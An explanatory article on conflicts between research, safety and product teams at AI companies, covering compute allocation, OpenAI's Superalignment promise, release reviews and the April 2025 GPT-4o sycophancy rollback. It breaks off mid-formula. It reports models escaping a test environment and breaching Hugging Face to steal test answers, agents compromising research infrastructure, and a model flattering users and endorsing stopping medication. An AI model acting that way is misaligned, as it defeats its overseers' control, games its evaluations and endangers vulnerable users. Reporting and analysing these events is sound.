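# Conflicts between research and product teams inside AI companies, and why governance structures fail to manage them

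## Who are the research, safety and product teams, and what do they disagree about?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, employ research teams to invent the models, safety teams to keep them from doing harm, and product teams to turn them into a business. These models are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data and can then write, answer questions or operate software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are services that run on such models. Since about 2023 these teams have clashed, often in public, over computing power, release dates, the publication of research and the overall pace of development.

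Research teams develop new methods and models. Their companies judge them mainly by scientific results, such as a higher score on a hard test or a training method that gets more out of the same compute (time on the specialised chips that train, test and run models). A research idea can take years to produce results, and many never do. Product teams build, launch and grow the services that customers use, and are judged by usage and revenue, which can be tracked daily. Safety teams look for, measure and reduce harms from models. Their job titles mention alignment, ethics or responsible AI, depending on the company. Their success is harder to see than that of the other teams, because harms that never happen don't show up in the data. Some safety staff test models that are about to be released, while others study how to control systems that don't exist yet.

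In practice the borders blur. Safety staff publish research, and researchers tune models for particular products.

### From first training to launch

A research team first pre-trains a model on vast amounts of data, teaching it to predict what comes next. Many models stop there or soon after. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data.

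A model meant for customers goes on to post-training, which turns the raw system into an assistant with a chosen manner and limits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps in unusual detail. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published description of good behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the finished model's character, so when staff set the weights, they are choosing between the aims of different teams well before any formal review.

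Models then go through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2025, OpenAI used fixed question sets to measure mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also spent long sessions talking to the model to catch what automatic tests might miss. Safety evaluations looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and a bad result could block a launch. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to make it misbehave (known as red teaming). OpenAI measured deception and hallucination (confident falsehood) too, but used those results mostly to track progress. It promised to let such behaviour block a release only after it had to withdraw an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which flattered users.

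The last step before launch was an A/B test, in which different users get different versions and the company compares their behaviour. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The release review is the set of checks and approvals that a model must pass before customers get it, and someone has to weigh the evidence and decide. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had put its safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The decision can be to release a model with limits. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that it would still release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*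 (2026).

The cycle then repeats. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, each with new post-training and a new round of tests.

### How research laboratories came to run mass products

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, both began as research laboratories without a consumer business. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months it had a mass audience and was competing with Google. Google responded in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, which it had owned since 2014, with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called the merger the company's latest move to keep from falling behind.

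The merged laboratory then took on more and more product work. In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that all work on building models would move into Google DeepMind, leaving a separate Google Research to pursue foundational computer science. The team behind the Gemini app also moved into Google DeepMind that October, and Reuters quoted Pichai as saying this would "improve feedback loops". By the summer of 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users.

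OpenAI reached a similar position from the opposite starting point, as a laboratory that built a consumer company around itself. Its leaders present this as good for science. When OpenAI reshuffled its senior staff, AiNews quoted a blog post in which the company wrote that real-world usage "helps make our research better". The claim has some merit, because customers' money pays for compute and customers find faults that test sets miss. But users also generate daily metrics that a company can use to judge all its other work, including work that was never meant to affect those metrics.

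### Where the teams sit

Microsoft keeps its most ambitious model-building apart from Copilot, its main AI product. In November 2025 it formed a Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, and in March 2026 it made that team his primary job and put other executives in charge of Copilot, GeekWire reported. A separate laboratory gives researchers some protection from weekly usage targets. But the separation is incomplete, because Suleyman kept a seat on the Copilot leadership team and promised staff that his team's models would improve products and cut the cost of running them.

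A company can instead place safety staff inside the groups whose work they check. Inside a product group, they see new features early, but they answer to a manager who has a launch date to meet. OpenAI currently puts them inside research. Zeff reported in WIRED that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of both research and safety. Chen's stated reason was that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Google made a similar move in 2024, when it shifted responsible AI staff from Google Research to DeepMind so that they would be closer to the people building models, and sent other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group. Working closer to researchers gives safety staff more information, but at OpenAI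 it also means that one executive now answers both for the progress of research and for the checks on it.

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of one merged organisation. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run Gemini model development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams together. When the app team and the researchers want the same chips, he can settle the dispute quickly, but he is also responsible for the app's growth.

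These arrangements tend not to last. Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, described a 2025 plan to divide Meta's AI staff into a new laboratory, a product team, an infrastructure team and the older Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), which works on longer-term questions. By March 2026 Meta had added an applied engineering organisation under a different executive. Fortune (2026) reported that observers widely saw this as a hedge to keep product work going while the new laboratory pursued longer-term aims.

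### Three conflicts that reports run together

AI companies have at least three different kinds of internal dispute that need different remedies, though news stories tend to describe them all as "safety versus profit".

Safety teams and product teams argue about how long to test a particular release, which results should stop a launch, and who makes the final decision. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web quoted this line in its account of the 2026 reorganisation.

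Long-term research and product work compete for resources even when nobody thinks a product is dangerous. TechBriefly (2026), drawing on reporting by the Financial Times, said that OpenAI had refused or cut back requests from researchers working outside language models, and that the teams behind its video and image generators were short of resources. Chen replied that OpenAI remained committed to foundational research and that putting research into use speeds up learning. The video and image generators are also products, so part of the dispute was between teams working on OpenAI's main product and teams working on its lesser ones.

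The main conflict in 2026 was over whether the companies should be training much more capable models at all, and how quickly. It pits many staff against executives, and a product team may have no part in it. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Soon afterwards more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development deliberately. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found the departure all the more striking because Anthropic has made responsible development part of its identity. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees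 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November many employees of both companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

"Staff against executives" is too simple a label. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), both executives and researchers see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. But signing required little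 of an executive, since the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about what a company should do alone while its rivals carry on.

*Researchers United*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, argues that staff see that differently from their leaders because they hear more critical voices, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price whatever the consequences. The last reason is weaker than it looks because many of these employees own shares, and the essay concedes that there is no sharp line between workers and owners.

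A stronger release review might settle a dispute between a safety team and a product team, and a protected budget might settle one over long-term research. Neither would do much to settle a dispute over pace, because that dispute is about training models and using them inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

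A single conflict can fit more than one category. Superalignment was a safety team, but it did long-term research and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's compute, so its conflicts were over resources as well as launches.

### Who formally decides

Three formal structures sit above the teams. A company's board of directors has the legal authority to appoint and dismiss the chief executive and to approve the company's largest decisions. OpenAI's board used that authority in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, who was back within days. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's business. A safety framework is a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for and what must happen at each level of risk. The "critical" label on Astra is one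 such level.

### What the evidence is worth

Almost everything that outsiders know about these disputes comes from people with a stake in them.

Post-mortems, the accounts companies publish after something has gone wrong, contain details that nobody else has. OpenAI's post-mortem on the GPT-4o episode is franker than most, but it is still the company's defence of itself. It covers a failure that users had already seen, and it uses "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell which team argued for what.

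Anonymous interviews reveal the disagreements behind that "we". Mills had more than two dozen sources, so one aggrieved employee is unlikely to have invented the account. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources worked on safety, and people who risk their jobs to talk to reporters usually want something to change. Companies also often dispute what is reported. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). At Meta, a former employee told Fortune (2025) that FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, answered that it was making "a new beginning". Both had inside knowledge and a reason to see it the way they did.

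Resignation statements are signed by people who have given up a job, but they still overstate discontent, because people who leave angry speak more than people who stay content. People also leave for mixed reasons. One Anthropic researcher, whose exit in February 2026 featured in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), was leaving partly to write poetry. The coverage can also obscure how few people are involved. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* concerned seven people, all of whom moved to other teams. The company had roughly 4,500 employees a few months later, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for The Information.

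Court records can include sworn testimony and messages that staff wrote without expecting outsiders to read them. But lawyers choose the extracts to win a case that may be about something else, such as a contract. Academic interview studies put similar questions to many people and explain their methods. But they rely on volunteers, usually withhold employers' names, and can be years old when published, which is a problem in an industry that reorganises every few months.

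In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' papers mostly covered testing and adjusting models before launch. Only 4 per cent dealt with high-stakes issues after launch, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. Strauss and colleagues suspect commercial motives, since findings of harm could hurt sales. That is plausible, but the universities' figure was only 6 per cent, and they don't have chatbot sales to protect. Their low figure may partly reflect their lack of access to the companies' records of how people use these systems. The count also excludes any research the companies did not publish.

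Some of the best evidence is what managers tell their own staff when it reflects badly on the company. In the memo on OpenAI's safety reorganisation, Chen wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly" and that the company had bigger problems coordinating on safety than ever. Outside critics had been saying much the same.

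## Why do long-term and safety research lose computing power to products?

AI companies use the same specialised chips to train new models, run researchers' experiments and answer customers' questions, and they never have enough of them. Fortune (2026), in an article about staff leaving the start-up Thinking Machines, explained that a "compute constrained" company can't pursue open-ended research, train its latest models and serve its existing customers all at once. Another Fortune (2026) article found that chips were scarce even inside Nvidia, which designs most of them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called sharing out chips "pain and suffering".

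### Who hands out the chips

OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to a February 2026 Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. In 2024, leaders reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and a team that needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

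An executive who grants researchers' request for computing power gives up measurable revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put OpenAI's revenue from August to December 2025 at $6 billion and the cost of the compute that served its models at about $4 billion. By those figures, each dollar spent on that compute brought in about $1.50 within months. Nobody can put a comparable figure on an experiment that might prove useful in three years, or on a safety method for models that don't exist yet. OpenAI's leaders admit that products and research compete for compute. Brockman said in a video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

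### The promise of a fifth

In 2023 OpenAI made a public promise that should have protected safety research from this competition. On 5 July it announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute", so a shortage of chips would undermine the whole approach. Leike was pleased with the promised share of computing power, writing at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

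In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that, over the following four years, it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to working out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It called the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but said it expected many teams to contribute. Read strictly, the promise didn't entitle Superalignment to the whole 20 per cent. However, the announcement opened by mentioning the new team and the 20 per cent in a single sentence, so readers could naturally have taken the figure as the team's budget.

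The words "to date" also tied the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that it then had 100 units of compute, each a block of chips running all year, and that it later grew to 1,000 units. The promise could mean very different things:

| Reading of the promise | Units per year | Share when OpenAI has 100 units | Share when OpenAI has 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of 2023 capacity, in each of the four years | 20 | 20% | 2% |
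| A fifth of one year's 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20, rising to 200 | 20% | 20% |

Journalists reported the figure differently from the start. The Decoder described it as 20 per cent of "today's secured computing power", while a South China Morning Post headline described it as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, without giving a date.

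Growth of this size was realistic. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The chips also improved, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, 100 units at the end of 2023 would have become 1,600 two years later, and a fixed allotment of 20 units would have fallen from 20 per cent of the total to 1.25 per cent. Under the narrow readings, keeping the promise therefore took a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power each year.

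Superalignment didn't last long enough for the growth to matter much. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent even of the July 2023 compute, and that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions. One source said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Because the promise had a distant deadline and no schedule, it could have meant 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth, in which case OpenAI had not yet broken its word when it closed the team after ten months.

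Kahn's anonymous sources knew the team's work, and some may well have been describing refusals of their own requests. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, but that person may have been one of Kahn's sources. Still, both accounts agree with what Leike said under his own name.

Five sources told Kahn that the team's compute shortages grew worse after Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for as a board member. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team would have depended less on Sutskever's standing if it had had an agreed number of chips.

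Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work in the company.

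Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and set out a different approach to safety. According to Kahn, it put much more weight on testing models already in development than on theoretical ideas for controlling future ones. This is scientifically reasonable, since researchers can check their ideas against a model they have. But Superalignment ran experiments too. In December 2023 it published a paper in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. And a company that concentrates on models in development will tend to fund safety work that helps with the next release.

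### The code red

Long-term researchers with no particular interest in safety have run into the same shortage. On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Google's new Gemini 3 model had beaten OpenAI's on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting much better at writing code. The memo also told staff to delay work on autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI's most important product took priority over everything else, including other commercial projects as well as research.

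The Financial Times spoke to ten current and former employees about how this shift affected research. The Irish Times version of the article adds that some researchers outside language models did get compute, but too little to validate their ideas. This may be worse than a refusal, because the researcher spends months on a project without getting a convincing result and then has a weaker case for the next request. One former senior employee felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person said that life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political".

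The best-known departure was that of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. He left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continual learning, meaning models that go on learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. (Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham, whom the article also linked to the shift, had other complaints.)

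Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki simply disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. WIRED's report, as summarised in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, also described a dispute over research direction, in which the company sided with Pachocki. Tworek blamed the company's priorities. He told the podcast Core Memory that he wanted to do risky fundamental research and could no longer do it at a company where measures such as user growth come first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.

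These explanations are compatible. A chief scientist has to turn down good researchers, and may be right to do so. But Pachocki was choosing between an approach that was already improving ChatGPT and one that might take years to produce results, in a company that had just declared an emergency over ChatGPT. His scientific judgement and the commercial pressure both favoured the first, so an outsider can't tell how much each influenced him. It would help to know whether he funded other long shots that year.

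### Does research get most of the compute?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Financial Times that "long-term, foundational research" still accounts for most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers proposed themselves.

Outside estimates partly support him. For 2024, Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on serving its models, which would put research and training at about 70 per cent. For 2025, Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for research and development. OpenAI's compute budget that year was roughly a third of the $50 billion that Epoch AI says it has committed to spend in 2026, which would put the research share at a little over half. These shares are rough because they mix reports with projections, but research appears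 to have kept its majority while serving customers took a growing share.

Chen's claim is stronger than these figures support, though, because "research and development" includes training the next version of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small part of research compute, so most of it goes to experiments and other development work. But some of those experiments prepare for the next big training run. Chen could be right about the total, and the former employees could also be right that a researcher with an unfashionable idea can't get enough chips to test it.

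Brockman has since described the competition as even tighter. In an interview summarised in Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, he said that OpenAI had moved compute away from Sora and had only two top priorities left, a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems at work. It did not have enough compute to support both fully.

Anthropic has published large totals for its compute spending, but no breakdown showing how much compute its safety researchers get. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's future plans,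 based on the same stock-market filing.

The filing does give some idea of what Anthropic wants research for. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. In that plan, the most ambitious research is also the most commercial. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may just be presentation, since the filing has to appeal to investors, but those investors may later hold the company to what the filing says.

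At Google DeepMind, research and the Gemini app report to the same executive, so many disputes over chips may be settled before outsiders hear of them. At Meta, people argued publicly about whether the FAIR laboratory was dying, but the argument was about its general prospects, and outsiders couldn't learn from it whether the lab had lost chips, or to whom.

### Why companies steer research towards the market

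*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers an economic explanation for this pattern. It models when a line of research should move from a university to a company. In the model, scientists like choosing their own projects and will accept lower pay for that freedom. A company pays more but can direct its scientists to the work that earns the most.

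In the model, a new product requires several stages of research and is worth V if every stage succeeds. Each stage succeeds with probability p. At each stage, scientists can take a practical approach, which can move the project forward, or an alternative, which can't. A scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α. Universities let scientists choose and pay them R, the amount they could earn in another profession. Companies always insist on the practical approach. This leaves a scientist who prefers the alternative worse off by z, so scientists demand R + (1 − α)z to work for a company.

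At the last stage, a company can expect to make pV − R − (1 − α)z. A university can expect αpV − R, because its scientists choose the practical approach only some of the time. The company does better whenever pV is greater than z, that is, when the expected prize outweighs the scientists' dislike of taking orders. At earlier stages, the prize is only the value of reaching the next stage, which is much smaller, so giving scientists freedom works better.

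Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten stages. Near the end, a company wants every available scientist working on the task, and paying each of them an extra $100,000 a year hardly matters. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the later stages will succeed, so success there is worth about $10 million. The extra pay matters much more at that point, and it may be worth paying scientists less and letting them choose what to work on.

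The model also explains how a company can abandon research that is worth doing. Suppose one project is two stages from the market and a more basic one is five stages away. The basic project might be worth more overall if scientists worked on it for university pay, but lose money at company pay. A company would then put all its scientists on the applied project.

The model fits AI companies in two other ways. The company in it steers research by buying laboratory equipment that suits only the work it wants done, and executives who hand out computing credits have much the same power. In an extended version, managers must learn enough about a project to overrule the scientists, and they put more effort into this as the payoff gets closer, so companies become more controlling as their research nears the market. OpenAI moved closer to the market while Tworek worked there. It had about 30 employees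 when he joined and a product with 800 million users when he left.

But AI researchers are well paid, which complicates the picture. Aghion and colleagues rely on a study of job offers to new biology PhDs, which found a pay gap of roughly 20 to 30 per cent between jobs with and without scientific freedom. A former researcher told Fortune that Thinking Machines staff were getting "insane packages" to return to OpenAI. The model predicts high pay for people who give up their freedom, but companies also pay a lot for any rare skill that their rivals want. Only comparing different offers to the same researchers could separate the two explanations. Tworek's exit fits the model better, because the model allows for scientists who value freedom so highly that no salary will keep them.

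A bigger problem is that salaries are no longer the main cost. Compute makes up most of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, according to *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year with freedom and $1.25 million without it, and needs $5 million of compute either way. Granting freedom then saves 20 per cent of the salary but only 4 per cent of the total cost. In the original model, universities can afford to start projects at an earlier stage than companies only if αz is greater than R. If each researcher also needs compute costing c, αz must be greater than R + c. When c is very large, universities lose their advantage and researchers struggle to find anywhere to do early-stage work.

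The need for compute helps to explain why researchers who want freedom don't all leave. Fortune suggested that access to compute may have been a significant factor in the departures from Thinking Machines, because new laboratories lack the large computing clusters that established ones have. A researcher may have to choose between the freedom to pursue an idea and the chips to test it. The 2008 model doesn't include this choice.

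The model fits long-term research better than safety work, because it classifies projects by how many stages separate them from a commercial payoff, and some safety work will never have one. If a method prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects will never pay the company that invented it. This case fits an older theory that companies spend too little on research when they can't capture its benefits. Aghion and colleagues credit that theory to Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow and deliberately leave it out of their model. Researchers on a long-term project can at least promise executives a profitable product one day, but a safety team may have to ask for chips without being able to promise that.

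### Should safety teams ask for less?

One response is for safety teams to make requests that cause little disruption. On this view, a safety team does best by taking a modest share of compute, perhaps 5 per cent, and not delaying releases. Research and product teams care most about steps that have to happen one after another, because extra chips can't speed those up. A two-week delay to a launch pushes back everything that depends on it, while losing 5 per cent of the chips slows many experiments only a little. The teams may grumble about losing the chips but accept it.

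Even five per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would give safety researchers $2.5 billion worth of computing power, more than 300 times the $7.5 million that OpenAI gave to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent safety research. OpenAI itself points out that research requiring advanced models and a lot of compute is often difficult to do outside companies like its own.

Critics reply that this lets a company improve its reputation by pointing to a well-funded safety team while launching exactly the same models on the same dates. They see Superalignment as evidence, since OpenAI promised it enough compute to slow other work and then broke the promise. Defenders of the modest share answer that both sides can gain from a bargain even if no launch is delayed, provided that the research is good. They add that OpenAI probably lost more goodwill by breaking its promise than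 it gained by making it, and would have done better to promise less and deliver it.

Some safety work, such as a better method for training models to be honest, can be useful without delaying anything, as long as somebody applies it. But evidence that a finished model is dangerous is mainly useful for stopping or changing a launch, so a team that has agreed never to interfere with launches has given up most of the value of finding it.

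Safety work seems more likely to get compute when models can't run without it. In 2026 OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. In August it estimated that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a trained model). Monitoring uses more compute as the models do more work, so its share doesn't shrink as OpenAI grows, as the share promised to Superalignment would have. But this compute is used to monitor current models, not to do the long-term research that Superalignment was meant to do.

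OpenAI also had to divert compute to safety after its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the compute in reinforcement-learning experiments with its Astra class of models went to testing safety and security improvements, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On 7 August the company restricted Astra further because of its possible cyber capabilities, and over the following week the compute allocated to Astra-class models in these experiments fell by another 59 per cent. Other models received about 85 per cent of the compute that Astra lost.

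## Why do usage figures win over expert testers?

A safety team with enough compute still has to persuade someone to act on its findings. In April 2025, OpenAI employees who spent time talking to a new version of ChatGPT thought something was wrong with it, but the figures from ordinary users looked excellent. The company trusted the figures, launched the update and had to withdraw it within days.

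### How OpenAI chose version HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times reconstruction of the launch, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. One was Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 from a career in consumer products and was running ChatGPT by 2025. He said OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and the decision was controversial. Researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked him why it mattered whether anyone used the chatbot. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

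The update changed GPT-4o, the default model for most people. Engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, hoping for gains in science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. According to OpenAI, the update also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong, but people also like answers that flatter them.

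Training combines the reward signals, so a new signal reduces the influence of the old ones. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.4, while user feedback scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the honest answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. If user feedback gets 70 per cent of the weight, the flattering answer wins by the same margin, and training makes such answers more common. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update similarly combined to weaken the influence of its main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them whatever the facts), though each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

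The engineers narrowed the candidates to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them with a small number of users. A version that staff called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH also went through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's managers then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts disliked it. They released it, and by Friday 25 April every user had HH.

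### What did the testers flag?

OpenAI and some of its employees describe the testers' warning differently. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, though others felt the model was slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

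Both accounts could be true. To a manager, "flagged" may mean entered in a formal test report, not mentioned in a chat channel. The employees were also speaking months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong, and may have used "sycophancy" for something they had called a problem of tone at the time. Both sides also have reputations to protect. Managers who launched despite a vague unease seem to have misjudged the risk, but they look reckless if the testers had named the defect. The testers look better if they named it in advance. The dated messages in the channel would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them.

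If the testers named the problem, managers knew about it and chose not to act, and a better test might not have changed their minds. If the testers only felt that something was off, a test for sycophancy could have given them evidence.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release review, although it admits that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its published rules for model behaviour included "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. So the testers were arguing from impressions against numbers partly because OpenAI hadn't yet chosen to measure what worried them.

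### The rollback and the promise

OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law lists reports that the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Staff from several teams met and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

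The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was itself too flattering. In a post quoted by Fortune, Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI stopped at GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. An emergency leaves little time for better options, but OpenAI still made a milder form of the same choice by accepting flattery, which had no score, to keep gains that did.

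The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many crises would have happened anyway, or which version of ChatGPT was responsible, but they explain why flattery became a safety issue as well as an irritation.

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release review and might let volunteers try some updates early. In July Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had made the promised changes and still didn't know who had authorised the launch.

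### When a company can reward only one of two tasks

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published an economic model of "multitask" incentives that explains how rewarding one task can damage another. In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well.

Imagine a product team that puts effort x into raising usage and effort y into safety. It earns a for each unit of usage effort and b for each unit of safety effort. These rewards can include promotion and praise as well as money. The effort costs the team

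½(x² + y²) + ½xy.

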